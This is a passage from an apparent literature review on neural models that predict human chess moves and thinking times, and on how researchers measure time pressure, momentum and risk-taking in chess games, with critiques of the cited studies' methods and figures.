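|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board and ratings | 47.61% | 42.26% | 47.60% | 49.68% |
| Plus past moves | 52.85% | 47.42% | 52.97% | 54.94% |
| Plus time control and clock | 55.23% | 49.48% | 55.39% | 57.38% |

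The gains are similar in all 11 categories. Past moves add between 5.0 and 5.4 percentage points, and the time information adds another 2.1 to 2.6.

Kumar S concludes that ignoring past moves is the main weakness of models that use only the position. Maia-2 casts doubt on this, because Tang and colleagues designed it to use only the current position, yet its published accuracy on Rapid games is 53.25%. That is 5.6 points above Otter's board-only version and slightly above the Otter version that uses past moves.

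The test positions explain some of that gap. Otter's test includes the first 10 half-moves of each game, which the Maia test leaves out, and the board-only version matches 39.5% of them. Without those moves its accuracy would be about 49%, still 4 points below Maia-2. The rest could come from a weaker design or from less training. Kumar S trained the full model for 3 million steps over about 30 days, but the paper's training section gives no separate figures for the reduced versions.

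Stronger networks than Otter gain much less from the same kinds of information. Past positions added 1.4 points to the smallest Maia-3. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* compares two networks trained for the same number of steps on the same games, one with time information and one without. Time information added 0.73 points, and an average of 0.61 across three pairs of shorter training runs. Otter's gains are more than three times as large in both cases. The games differ, so the comparison is rough, but part of Otter's improvement probably makes up for weaknesses in its board-only version.

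Kumar S attributes Otter's 2-point lead over Maia-2 entirely to past moves and the clock. The lead is uncertain because it comes from comparing Otter's result on one set of games with Maia-2's published result on another.

### Why might past moves help?

Otter improves most over its board-only version in the first 10 half-moves, where it gains 12.6 points. These half-moves make up 15% of the test positions and contribute about a quarter of the total improvement. Kumar S believes that the moves reveal a player's style and favourite openings. This early in the game, the board provides most of that information too, because it nearly always shows which moves the players made, though not always their order. For example, a White pawn on e4 and a Black pawn on c5 show that Black chose the Sicilian Defence. A network that uses the board well should therefore gain little from a list of the moves.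 The large gain suggests that Otter uses the same information better when it comes as a list.

Most of the benefit of move history comes from the latest moves. When Kumar S gave the full model only the last five half-moves, its accuracy fell from 55.23% to 54.03%. With the last 10, it was 54.95%. Kumar S calculates that five half-moves preserve 84% of the advantage of history, but that figure includes the clock's contribution, and subtracting it leaves about 77%.

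This may simply be because the opponent has just attacked a piece, the players are in the middle of an exchange, or one of them is carrying out a short plan. Detecting a mood that builds up over a whole game would require a longer record. But the last five half-moves would include a blunder on the previous move, so the result doesn't rule out momentum.

Otter would also have to infer that a player had blundered, because its input lists the moves without engine evaluations, earlier positions or the time spent on each move. The network could in principle reconstruct the earlier positions and evaluate them, but Kumar S did not test whether it does.

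Past moves sometimes matter because of the rules. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, and the board alone doesn't show how often it has occurred. In *Tracking vs. Deciding*, Li and Jiang (2026) studied a model that reads only the sequence of moves. They removed the repeated moves from its input while keeping the current position the same, and this sometimes changed whether the model repeated the position. With the full record, it was less likely to repeat when it was ahead and more likely when it was equal or behind, as a sensible player would be.

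### ChessMimic: separate models for moves, time and results

In *ChessMimic*, Johnson (2026) returned to the original Maia's approach of using separate networks for each rating band. Each of the 14 bands has three networks, one each for predicting the move, the thinking time and the game's result. Johnson trained only the move network for players rated 1800 to 1900 from scratch, and used it as the starting point for the other 41. This may make the bands more consistent with each other than the nine Maias, which had no common starting point.

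All the networks receive the position and the last 12 half-moves. The move network also receives the player's rating and remaining time. The thinking-time network receives those inputs plus the opponent's clock and the seconds added per move, and the result network also receives both players' ratings.

Johnson replaced the usual cross-entropy penalty with the Brier score:

Σ (pₐ − yₐ)²

For each legal move a, pₐ is the predicted probability, and yₐ is 1 if the person played the move and 0 otherwise. Like cross-entropy, the Brier penalty is lowest on average when the probabilities match how often people choose each move. However, it is smaller than cross-entropy when a person plays a move that the network rated very unlikely. If the predicted probability of the played move is 0.1%, the Brier penalty is at most 2, while cross-entropy is 6.9.

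Johnson took one random position from each of 4.78 million Blitz games played in April 2026. ChessMimic matched 56.2% of the players' moves and Maia-2 matched 52.6%. Both models were tested on the same positions, unlike in Otter's comparison with Maia-2. In every rating band, ChessMimic's accuracy was between that of the small and medium versions of Maia-3, which receive past positions but no clock. Johnson didn't train a version without the clock or past moves, so we can't tell how much either contributed.

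#### Predicting the result

The clock helps predict who will win. Suppose we pick one position from which the player to move went on to win and another from which the player to move lost. A forecast from the ratings alone gives the first player the better chances 55.5% of the time. Adding the clocks raises this to 61.9%, and adding the material on the board as well raises it to 70.1%. ChessMimic reaches 77.7%.

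Johnson's figure for Maia-2 is 50.1%, no better than guessing, which is suspicious because even counting the pieces does much better. The player to move scored about 54% on average where Maia-2's number was lowest and about 55% where it was highest. We would expect roughly this pattern if the number was White's chances but the comparison used it as the chances of the player to move. One of Johnson's examples fits this explanation, because Black is about to be checkmated but the number implies a certain win for Black. The result is therefore probably weak evidence about Maia-2.

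#### Predicting thinking time

ChessMimic's predicted thinking times correlate with the actual times at 0.41, compared with 0.70 for Allie, which doesn't receive the clock as input. Johnson suggests that Allie benefits from learning across all ratings and from a heavier penalty for large errors. The two models were also tested on different games, so the comparison doesn't show that the clock is useless for predicting thinking time.

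The two networks in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* provide a fairer test. Time information reduced the average error in predicted thinking time from 3.45 to 2.33 seconds. When people had less than 5% of their starting time left, they took 1.2 seconds per move on average. The network with time information predicted 1.3 seconds, and the one without it predicted 3.1. Some of this benefit comes from the time information showing whether the game is Bullet or Rapid, which the other network's input didn't include.

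The networks also predict a separate thinking time for each candidate move, so an obvious recapture can get a short time even if other moves in the same position would take longer. This might address the complaint that Allie pauses before moves that need no thought, but nobody has yet tested these networks in games against people.

### What changes when only the clock changes

Players with little time left make more large mistakes. In Johnson's sample of Blitz moves, players lost at least 200 centipawns on 8.5% of moves when they had more than two minutes left and on 15.0% when they had less than five seconds. The share of moves that lost at least 100 centipawns rose much less, from 18.1% to 21.2%, so the increase was mainly in serious errors. But only 655 moves were made with less than five seconds left, and players usually run short of time late in the game, when the positions are different.

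To separate the effect of the clock from that of the position, Johnson kept 2,800 positions fixed and changed only the player's remaining time, from 120 seconds to one. The average loss expected from the model's probabilities rose from 88 to 116 centipawns, with increases in all 14 rating bands. The likeliest move changed in only about a fifth of positions, but the average probability of the likeliest move fell from 55% to 47%, and worse moves became more likely. Much of this effect doesn't show up in move-matching accuracy, which checks only whether the likeliest move was the one played.

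*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* reports a similar experiment on positions where the players really were short of time and its model blundered about as often as they did. When the researchers changed the model's inputs to show plenty of time and slower recent moves, its blunder rate in the positions with the most time pressure fell from 11.4% to 9.0%. In another sample, its blunder rate rose gradually from 5.2% with a full clock to 8.8% with 2% of the time left.

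The time information also improved accuracy most when players were short of time, as we would expect. The gain was 2.45 points when they had less than 5% of their time left, compared with 0.58 points when they had more than half. Kumar S doesn't break down Otter's gain by time left. About three quarters of Otter's training games are ten-minute games with no added time, where players make many moves with plenty of time left, so we can't assume that its 2.4-point gain comes mainly from moves made under time pressure.

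These experiments change only the model's input, and no player gets more or less time. A player may be short of time because they struggled with the position or were having a bad day. A network trained on such games may associate the mistakes caused by those problems with the clock. It would then predict fewer mistakes when the clock shows more time, even if extra time wouldn't have helped that player much.

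### Fast play in Bullet games

Most models that predict human moves learn from data that excludes Bullet games and time scrambles, but Li and Jiang's model learned from Bullet and Blitz games. It receives the time control and the player's rating but not the time left on the clock.

Li and Jiang tested it on 12,000 Bullet positions from players rated 2100 and above. It matched 55.2% of their moves, compared with 50.0% for the Rapid version of Maia-2 and 50.4% for the Blitz version. The lead was about 9 percentage points in the opening and 2 to 4 later. Li and Jiang acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because their model receives the whole game and Maia-2 only the current position. Maia-2 also treats everyone rated 2000 or above alike. Still, correctly predicting more than half of the moves shows that strong players don't move at random in Bullet.

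Their mistakes are also far from random, and even at this speed the position helps a good deal in predicting where they will happen. Li and Jiang compared the model's blunders with those of people in 314,418 Bullet positions, counting any loss of more than 100 centipawns as a blunder. The model blundered in 49% of the positions where the person did and in 6.6% of the others. These figures imply that just over half of the model's blunders came in positions where the person blundered too. Maia-2 showed a similar but slightly weaker pattern, blundering in 43% to 45% of the positions where people did.

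### Are fast decisions worse?

*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, a working paper, found that professional players were more likely to choose the engine's best move when they moved quickly. Kumar S cites it as evidence for the opposite claim, that faster decisions lead to worse play.

The published version, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, extends the analysis to more than 215,000 moves from games played face to face. The researchers compared moves by the same player within the same game and left out each player's first 15 moves. The table gives the change in the chance of playing the engine's best move for each extra 10 seconds of thought:

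| Time control | Moves | Basic comparison | Allowing for time left and measured difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 80,633 | −0.4 points | −0.3 points |
| Rapid | 62,825 | −2.2 points | −1.8 points |
| Blitz | 73,945 | −11.1 points | −9.2 points |

Ten seconds is a much larger share of the available time in Blitz. When Sunde and colleagues instead divided the moves at each time control into ten groups from fastest to slowest, the decline was about equally steep at all three time controls.

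As in the endgame study, slow moves probably look worse because people think longest when they are unsure. Suppose players take 10 seconds in easy positions and find the best move 80% of the time. In hard positions they take a minute and find it 50% of the time, but would find it only 40% of the time if they rushed. Thinking longer then helps in the hard positions, but slow moves are still 30 percentage points less likely than quick ones to be the best move.

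The researchers tried to account for difficulty by measuring how many positions the engine had to search and how much worse the second-best move was than the best. The pattern remained, probably because neither measure fully captures how hard a position seems to a person. They found the same pattern when they judged the moves with an engine that searched only a few moves ahead, so the pattern doesn't depend on comparing people with an engine that looks much further ahead than they do.

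They also checked how often players chose the move that Maia predicted. Slow moves matched Maia's prediction less often than fast ones, and this link between time and matching was even stronger than it was for the engine's best move. A long think is therefore a sign that the move will be harder to predict.

#### Moving fast by choice and by necessity

Players can move fast even when they have plenty of time left, so move speed and time pressure need to be considered separately. Sunde and colleagues found that, among moves that took equally long, players with more time remaining chose the best move slightly more often. In classical games, an extra 30 minutes on the clock was associated with an increase of about 2.4 percentage points in how often they did so. This supports the broader claim in Kumar S's paper that time pressure harms play, even though that paper gets the result about speed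 backwards.

Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, distinguished fast moves made under time pressure from other fast moves in games from 11 world championship matches. The players had 150 minutes for their first 40 moves and then received more time. Fast moves, those made in less than a minute, usually had smaller errors on average than slow ones. The exception was moves 36 to 40, just before the deadline, when the average error on fast moves rose sharply. After move 40, the players slowed down and their errors shrank again.

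The longer players spent on a move, the more errors they made, but the smaller those errors were. Vidulich and Tsang suggest that thinking may have prevented some of the worst mistakes in difficult positions.

They also compared the same 20 grandmasters in slow and Blitz tournaments held in 1998 and 1999, using 104 pairs of games between the same opponents. The average loss per move was 0.20 pawns in the slow games and 0.38 in Blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in Blitz. Because the rules set the speed, players couldn't save their time for the hard positions, so this is better evidence than comparing fast and slow moves within a game that less time causes more errors.

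### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

If Kumar S's idea of momentum is right, a player who has just made a mistake will play differently on the next move. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* includes a simple check of this. Professionals were about 2 percentage points more likely to play the engine's best move if they had also done so on their previous turn, after controlling for the difficulty measures, thinking time and the player's overall performance in that game.

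The true link may be somewhat stronger, because comparing moves within a game understates it. In the data, each player makes about 25 moves per game, and about 14 of these are the engine's best. If the order were random, a best move would leave 13 best moves among the other 24 (54%), while any other move would leave all 14 (58%). By chance alone, players would therefore seem about 4 points less likely to play a best move after another best move. They were 2 points more likely, which suggests a real difference of roughly 6 points.

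But good moves can follow each other without any psychological momentum. One position usually resembles the next, so a player who understands the first will probably understand the second, and every move in a forced series can be easy. The study also counts every move other than the engine's first choice as a miss. These misses make up 43.5% of all moves, and many are reasonable, so the result is weak evidence about what happens after a serious blunder.

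Players also didn't slow down after missing the best move. They spent about eight seconds less on their next move than after finding it, a small difference when the average move took 2.7 minutes. They took about 15 seconds longer when the opponent had missed the best move, perhaps because they were looking for a way to take advantage.

A serious blunder could lead to more mistakes by making the position worse. Regan found that players' average errors are larger when they are behind, and someone who has just blundered is often behind. Frustration might add to this, but we would need to compare players in equally bad positions to find out.

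Mistakes cluster even when a model plays itself. Li and Jiang looked for a point in each of their models' self-play games after which moves that lost more than 500 centipawns became much more common. They found such a point in 63% of games by an early model and 20% of games by the final one. They think that one error leads to unusual positions in which the model loses track of the pieces and errs again. Looking for a sudden rise makes the change seem sharper than it is, but frustration can't explain the models' repeated mistakes.

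A better test of momentum would compare players with the same rating and time left who reached the same position, some after their own blunder and others after steady play by both sides. If the first group made more mistakes afterward, the position itself couldn't explain the difference. But those players might have understood the game less well from the start.

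## Risk in online games and in the choice of opening

Chess engines grade a move by the best reply to it, so their grades don't distinguish an oversight from a gamble. A player may choose a move that has only one good reply, hoping that the opponent will miss it, and the engine will grade the move as a mistake. Some of the errors in the game archives are therefore probably risks that players took on purpose. Researchers need a way to measure the risk in a move or an opening before they can find out who takes such risks and when.

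### Risk in a game without dice

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so the outcome of a move depends largely on what the opponent does next. Carow and Witzig (2024), in *Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess*, call this uncertainty about the opponent's choice strategic risk. They explain it with a small game, adapted from work by Calford, in which one player picks A, B or C and the other picks X or Y. The first player receives these payoffs:

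| Choice | Against X | Against Y | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 14 | 19.5 | 30.25 |
| B | 14 | 25 | 19.5 | 30.25 |
| C | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The last two columns are based on X and Y being equally likely. Someone who picks C gives up 1.5 points on average to be sure of getting 18, which suggests that they dislike risk.

In chess, some replies are much more likely than others, so it makes sense to weight each reply by how often people play it. If people choose reply i with probability pᵢ, and it leaves the first player with a win probability of wᵢ, then

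average m = Σ pᵢwᵢ

risk = √(Σ pᵢ(wᵢ − m)²)

Suppose a player can choose between a safe move and a risky one:

| Move | Opponent's reply | How often people play it | Player's win probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Best reply | 50% | 49% |
| Safe | Any other | 50% | 51% |
| Risky | Best reply | 60% | 30% |
| Risky | Any other | 40% | 80% |

Both moves give an average win probability of 50%, but the risk is 1 percentage point for the safe move and about 24 points for the risky one. An engine's evaluation is based only on the best reply, so it is 49% for the safe move and 30% for the risky one. By the 10-point threshold that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used, the risky move is a blunder, although it wins just as often on average against these opponents. Against stronger opponents who find the best reply 90% of the time, its average drops to 35%.

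Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Gambits*, calculate the risk of gambits, openings in which a player gives up material, usually a pawn, for more active pieces. In one position from the Danish Gambit, 92% of opponents in a database of expert games chose a queen move that leaves White with a 47% win probability. The other four replies listed leave White with 64% to 87%. The risk would be about 14 percentage points if all five replies were equally likely, but it is about 7 when they are weighted by frequency. The paper prints 19 points, which its own formula doesn't give for these numbers. Weaker opponents would probably miss the queen move more often, making the gambit riskier but also more rewarding.

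### Judging risk by the opening

Most earlier studies measured risk once per game, by the opening. This requires no engine, because chess databases sort openings into 500 standard codes. Gerdes and Gränsmark (2010), in *Strategic Behavior across Gender*, asked eight strong players, five men and three women, to label each code as solid or aggressive for each side. A label counted only if at least six of the eight agreed. For example, after White advances the king's pawn and Black replies with the pawn to c5, White can move a pawn to c3, which is solid, or offer a pawn with d4, which is aggressive.

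Gerdes and Gränsmark applied the labels to 1.4 million tournament games from 1997 to 2007, played by about 15,000 people, mostly rated 2000 or higher. Players chose solid openings in about 47% of games and aggressive ones in about 20%. After adjusting for age, rating, region and number of games, women were 2 percentage points more likely than men to choose a solid opening and 2 points less likely to choose an aggressive one. These differences hardly varied with playing strength, even though women made up 17% of players rated around 2000 and only about 1% of those above 2600.

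Men also chose solid openings about 1.3 percentage points less often against women than against men. This difference is between games played by the same men, so it can't come from bolder men happening to meet more women. Women chose solid openings equally often against both sexes, but were somewhat more likely to choose an aggressive opening against a higher-rated woman.

#### Did the extra aggression cost men points?

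Gerdes and Gränsmark call the men's behaviour irrational, because men who played solid openings against women were 1.5 points more likely to win. But they left out draws, which can make a risky opening look worse than it is. Suppose a favourite gets these results:

| Opening | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average score | Wins among decided games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 66.7% |
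| Aggressive | 50% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 62.5% |

The two openings score equally well, but the aggressive one appears 4 points worse when draws are excluded. Men in the data were rated about 100 points higher than women on average, so they were often the favourites. Adjusting for ratings doesn't remove the distortion from excluding draws. The evidence that men play differently against women is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they score worse as a result.

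*Beauty Queens and Battling Knights* (Dreber, Gerdes and Gränsmark, 2010) used the same type of labels to study whether an opponent's attractiveness affects risk-taking. People recruited through an online job site rated photos of 626 players. Men chose riskier openings against women rated more attractive, without getting better results, while women's openings didn't depend on the opponent's looks. In a 2011 ChessBase article, also titled *Beauty Queens and Battling Knights*, Gränsmark says each photo received about 50 ratings. The effect on men was only about one percentage point, and the slight drop in their results could easily be due to chance.

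#### Measuring an opening by its results

Another way to measure risk is by how much an opening's results vary. In *Risk taking in adversarial situations*, Chassy and Gobet (2015) counted a win as 100%, a draw as 50% and a loss as 0%, and calculated the standard deviation of the results after each first move. It was 41.45 points after 1.e4, the king's pawn advance, and 40.02 points after 1.d4, the queen's pawn advance, so they called 1.e4 risky and 1.d4 conservative.

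Chassy and Gobet then compared the first moves in 667,599 games by players rated 2000 or higher, grouping the players by country into the "civilizations" of the political scientist Samuel Huntington. Players from mostly Buddhist countries opened with 1.e4 in 56.9% of games, compared with 42.2% for players from Israel, which formed its own group. They report this as a difference of about 35% in the use of the riskiest strategy.

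That figure makes the difference in risk seem far larger than it is, because the two first moves are almost equally risky by the study's own measure. Combining each group's mix of first moves with these standard deviations gives about 40.9 points for one group and 40.7 for the other. Buddhist countries also contributed only 2,060 games, compared with 366,865 from Western countries.

As a second measure, Chassy and Gobet counted draws before move 15 between players of similar strength. Players from mostly Orthodox countries agreed such a draw in about one game in twelve, more than any other group. Among players rated 2600 or higher, the groups did not clearly differ. An early draw is a clearer sign of risk avoidance than the choice of first move, but it may also reflect tiredness or tournament standings.

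In *Influence of Experts’ Domain-specific Knowledge on Risk Taking in Adversarial Situations*, Chassy and Gobet (2020) again used first moves to compare players of different strength. In games between equals, amateurs rated 1600 to 1799 opened with 1.e4 in 56.7% of games and masters in 51.4%. Amateurs played it less often against masters (52.2%), but there were only 341 such games, so the difference may be due to chance.

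Masters played 1.e4 less often than amateurs did, but not necessarily because they dislike risk more. In the data that Chassy and Gobet used to measure risk, White won slightly more often after 1.e4 than after the conservative moves (39.6% against 38.9%) but lost considerably more often (33.7% against 30.9%). White's average score was therefore about one percentage point lower after 1.e4, so a master who cared only about the score might also choose it less often. These figures combine players of all levels, so part of the gap in score may come from weaker players choosing 1.e4 more often.

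### Openings also reflect study and fashion

Players learn openings at home, often years before a particular game. Gerdes and Gränsmark treat the choice of opening as a sign of attitude to risk because, they argue, people pick openings to suit their temperament. But people also play what their coach taught them, what their friends play or what they have had time to memorise.

Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023), in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, studied how move choices spread among players, using 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019. They compared the games with a simple model in which players copy moves at random from the previous year's games. Some moves departed from this model, spreading in ways that fit copying top players or moves that had scored well. Others seemed to benefit from being rare, perhaps because opponents hadn't prepared for them.

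The researchers give the Berlin Defence as an example of fashion, because it became popular after Vladimir Kramnik used it to win the world championship in 2000. In a main line of the Sicilian Defence, players have largely abandoned one pawn move in recent years, while another has quickly become popular. Chess players' attitude to risk is unlikely to have changed so suddenly, and computer analysis and imitation are simpler explanations.

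This objection is most serious for comparisons between countries, because players from the same country may share coaches, books and heroes. It matters less when researchers compare the same man's games against men and against women, because his training is the same in both, though he may still prepare differently for different opponents. Opening labels also give a single value for the whole game, as Carow and Witzig point out, so they can't show whether a player takes more risks after falling behind.

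### Risk-taking over a lifetime

In *Risk Preferences*, Cameron, Maitra and colleagues developed a new measure of risk and applied it to about 10 million tournament games from 137 countries, played over more than 50 years. The long record let them follow the same people as they aged instead of comparing young players with old ones. Willingness to take risks fell fastest before about age 30, levelled off somewhat between 40 and 60, and then declined slowly.

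Players who took more risks than others their age when young tended to do so later too, even though both they and their peers had become more cautious. This suggests that a player's approach to risk is partly a lasting trait. However, a lasting habit of playing certain openings could produce the same pattern, to the extent that the risk measure reflects opening choice.

Following the same players over time removes fixed differences between people, but chess also changes as they age. A player who turned 20 in 1985 and 50 in 2015 grew older while computers were transforming preparation. Comparing people who reached the same age in different decades can help separate the effects of age from the effects of changes in chess. The players come from many countries, so the pattern is less likely to come from one national chess culture, but this doesn't show which countries' players take the most risks.

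Men's and women's risk-taking also changed differently with age. Cameron and colleagues suggest this could explain why earlier studies disagree about sex differences. In Gerdes and Gränsmark's data, women were 25 on average and men were 34. Their adjustment for age assumes the same age pattern for both sexes, so their 2-point estimate may overstate the difference at some ages and understate it at others.

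### Scoring single moves

In *Risk-taking in adversarial games*, Holdaway and Vul (2021) studied individual moves rather than openings. They devised an algorithm that calculates how risky each move is and applied it to more than a billion online games. They assume that the risk of a decision often depends on how much the opponent's possible responses vary, unlike in a lottery, where the uncertainty comes from chance and no opponent is trying to win.

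Any measure built on this idea must specify which replies to consider, how good the position is after each one, and how much weight each reply gets. The weights can matter as much as the positions. In the Danish Gambit, they halved the measured risk. Scoring every move also lets researchers compare a player's choices at different points in the same game, after the opening has been decided.

Holdaway and Vul found that people's willingness to take risks depends on the state of the game. They also found that players adjust their risk-taking to the opponent, and that experts and novices do so differently.

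Adjusting to the opponent can make sense even for a player with no taste for risk. The safe and risky moves in the example are equally good against opponents who find the best reply 60% of the time, but the risky move is better against weaker opponents and worse against stronger ones. Experts may also be better than novices at judging which replies an opponent is likely to miss, so the two groups could adjust differently.

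### Why the player who is behind should gamble

Kahneman and Tversky found that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they face a loss. A chess player who plays safe when ahead and gambles when behind seems to fit that pattern, but a player who only wants the highest possible score would often do the same.

Suppose a risky move is equally likely to gain or lose two pawns, while a safe move leaves the evaluation unchanged. On the Lichess curve, these are the player's win probabilities:

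| | Four pawns behind | Level | Four pawns ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe move | 18.7% | 50.0% | 81.3% |
| Gamble fails | 9.9% | 32.4% | 67.6% |
| Gamble succeeds | 32.4% | 67.6% | 90.1% |
| Average of the gamble | 21.1% | 50.0% | 78.9% |

The gamble adds about 2.5 percentage points for the player who is behind and subtracts the same amount for the player who is ahead. When a player is already losing, falling two more pawns behind hardly matters, while winning two back helps a lot. The gamble is neutral when measured in pawns, so researchers who used centipawns could mistake good judgement for a bias.

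A losing player can also try to make the opponent's task harder. The Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, one of Cameron's co-authors, writes in *The Complete Chess Swindler* that the best practical chance in a lost position is often a move other than the computer's first choice. The book defines a swindle as deliberately provoking a blunder from an objectively lost position and escaping with a draw or a win (quoted in British Chess News, 2020). Some of the larger errors that Regan found among players who were behind may be attempted swindles.

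#### When the match matters more than the game

The score in a match can also make risk worthwhile. Cut the Knot's *Right Strategy for a Weaker Player* considers a two-game match in which the weaker player can choose between two styles. The daring style wins 45% of games and loses 55%, while the safe style draws 90% and loses 10%. Both styles score 0.45 points a game on average, so they differ only in risk.

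The best plan is to play daringly when the match is level or the player is behind, and safely after taking the lead:

| First game | Second game | Probability | Result of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Draw | 40.5% | Won |
| Win | Loss | 4.5% | Tie-break |
| Loss | Win | 24.75% | Tie-break |
| Loss | Loss | 30.25% | Lost |

The player also plays daringly in the tie-break and wins it 45% of the time, so the total chance of winning the match is 40.5% plus 45% of 29.25%, or about 53.7%. Adjusting risk to the score is enough to make the weaker player the favourite. Playing daringly in every game would give only a 42.5% chance, and a player who always played safely could never win a game.

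#### What would show a bias

Gambling can make sense in level positions too. Figures from Maharaj and colleagues suggest that the Smith-Morra Gambit barely lowers White's average chance of winning. The gambit begins with the pawn move to d4 that is the aggressive choice in Gerdes and Gränsmark's example. White's win probability is 54.9% before the gambit and 48% if Black accepts the pawn, but only 32% of opponents accepted it. Averaged over the five replies that Maharaj and colleagues list, weighted by frequency, White's win probability is 54.6%. They nevertheless describe players of gambits as irrational, because the engine's evaluation drops after a gambit if the opponent replies well. They argue that these players like the small chance of a large gain and should care only about the average.

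This calculation looks only one reply ahead, and the five replies cover 89% of games. Still, it shows why an engine's evaluation isn't enough to call a risk irrational. Better evidence of a bias toward risk would be players often choosing risky moves when a safer one has a higher average win probability against the kind of opponents they face. Often choosing the safer move when a risky one has the higher average would suggest a bias toward caution.

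Human move models could provide the weights for such a test, and Maharaj and colleagues suggest using Maia. Carow and Witzig instead use a measure of how difficult the resulting positions are for people. Rated online games would suit the test well because the score usually affects only the player's rating, and there is often no match to win. Researchers would still need to check that the model's probabilities are accurate in losing positions, where a small error in the estimated chance of a blunder can change whether a gamble appears to have been worth taking.

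## Time pressure and risk at the chess World Cup

Carow and Witzig studied whether time pressure makes strong players more cautious. They measured the risk of about 162,000 moves from six World Cups, which are FIDE knockout tournaments where tied matches continue with faster and faster games. Players chose slightly safer moves as their clocks ran down, and riskier ones after making a mistake. The study was published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* in 2025. The figures below come from the 2024 working paper.

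### Learning difficulty from grandmaster games

A player choosing a move cares about both who will stand better afterwards and how hard the position will be to play. Engines measure only who stands better. To measure difficulty, Carow and Witzig trained a network to predict how large a mistake a strong player will make in a given position.

The training data came from about 2 million games from 1975 to 2021 by players rated at least 2400, excluding the World Cups. Stockfish calculated how many centipawns each move lost. The data covered each player's first 40 moves and excluded positions where one side was already more than two pawns ahead, which left about 71 million moves. Players chose the engine's best move or an equally good one 58% of the time.

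The network's design follows Maia's. It receives the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is and a few facts such as castling rights, but no ratings, clock times or earlier moves. It outputs a single number, the expected loss in centipawns, rather than a probability for every move. Carow and Witzig call this number the position's difficulty. It doesn't show which wrong move people will choose or how the loss is spread among players. A difficulty of 45 could mean that everyone loses about 45 centipawns, or that nine players in ten lose nothing and the tenth loses 450.

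The average position in the World Cup's slow games has a difficulty of about 18. An endgame in which neither side can threaten much scores 10. A position from 2017 scores 93 because several pieces are under attack and neither king is safe.

The network's predictions for single moves are rough, with a root-mean-square error of about 40 centipawns. Some of this error is unavoidable because people vary in their choices. But the error of a much simpler linear model is only about half a centipawn larger, which suggests that the network learned little about difficulty that the simpler model missed. Carow and Witzig don't compare the network with a program that always guesses the average, so it is hard to tell how much of the real variation in difficulty the network captures.

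### From difficulty to risk

To measure the risk of a move, Carow and Witzig first have Stockfish find the opponent's five best replies, searching 15 half-moves ahead. They drop any reply that is more than 300 centipawns worse than the best one. After each remaining reply it is the first player's turn again, and the network estimates how difficult that next move will be. The risk is the variance of these difficulties:

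risk = (1/5) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

Here dᵢ is the difficulty after reply i, and d̄ is the average over the five replies. The risk is low if the player's next move will be about equally hard whatever the opponent does.

Carow and Witzig illustrate this with a game between Brkic and Barrientos from the 2021 World Cup. The players had castled on opposite sides, and White had just pushed a pawn to a6 to weaken the position of Black's king. Black replied by moving a pawn to b6. Stockfish rated pushing a pawn to f4 to attack White's king higher.

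| Black's move | Centipawns lost | Variance of difficulty | Standard deviation | Hardest next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b6 (played) | 115 | 23 | 4.8 | 49 |
| f4 (engine's choice) | 0 | 445 | 21.1 | 62 |

By these figures, each of the five replies to b6 would leave Black with a next move of difficulty 33 or more, while at least one reply to f4 must leave a difficulty of 25 or less. The riskier move, f4, could therefore have made Black's next decision much easier as well as harder.

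Carow and Witzig say that risk aversion could explain a choice like b6. The aversion would have to be strong, since Black was already 77 centipawns behind and b6 lowered Black's win probability from 43% to 33% on the Lichess curve. Black may instead have misjudged one of the two moves.

### Comparing the measure with experts' labels

The strong players who labelled openings as solid, neutral or aggressive for earlier studies provide a check on the measure. If it captures risk, moves in aggressive openings should score higher, and they do:

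| Type of opening | Variance compared with solid openings |
|---|---|
| Solid for both players | – |
| Solid for one, neutral for the other | +1% |
| Neutral for both | +10% |
| Solid for one, aggressive for the other | +16% |
| Neutral for one, aggressive for the other | +17% |
| Aggressive for both | +29% |

These figures adjust for how risky the other good moves in each position were. The order stayed the same when Carow and Witzig left out each player's first 10 moves, so it doesn't come only from the opening moves that the experts had judged. The agreement is modest, though, because the largest gap is only about 15% of the measure's standard deviation across moves.

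The game results give weaker support for the risk measure. A player's average risk in a game had no clear link with whether the game ended in a draw, although risky openings are supposed to produce fewer draws. In decisive games, players who took more risks won more often, but Carow and Witzig don't know which caused which. The measure may capture how unpredictable a position is to play but not how uncertain the result is.

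### Using tiebreaks to study the clock

Each World Cup match begins with two classical games, in which each player gets 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. If the score is 1–1, the players continue with two rapid games of 25 minutes per player, then two games of 10 minutes and two of 5, all with extra time added per move. Of the 908 matches, 390 went to rapid games. The players' average rating was 2674, roughly that of the world's 56th best player.

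Carow and Witzig used each player's first 40 moves. They left out forced moves and positions where even a very shallow engine search found one clearly best move, such as an obvious recapture.

Comparing moves made with more and less time left on the clock would be misleading, because risky play uses up time. A player in a complicated game thinks for longer and so has less time left later, when the game is probably still complicated. In the simplest comparison, risk is therefore 0.36% higher for each minute less on the clock.

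To get around this, they fitted a model of the form

ln(risk) = α · T + controls + a baseline for each player in each game

where T is the number of minutes left. The controls are the move number, the engine's evaluation, the difficulty of the current position and the average risk of the other moves among the engine's five best. The baseline removes everything that stays the same throughout a game, such as the opponent, the opening and the player's usual style.

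They then used instrumental variables, replacing the actual time left with the time expected from the time control and move number alone. The tournament rules set the time control, so a player who thinks for a long time in a complicated position doesn't change this expected time.

By the 60th half-move, players have typically used about 70 minutes of their starting time in a classical game and 18 in a rapid one. The method tests whether risk falls further during classical games, where the clock drops more, than during rapid ones. It doesn't measure whether classical games are riskier overall, because each game has its own baseline.

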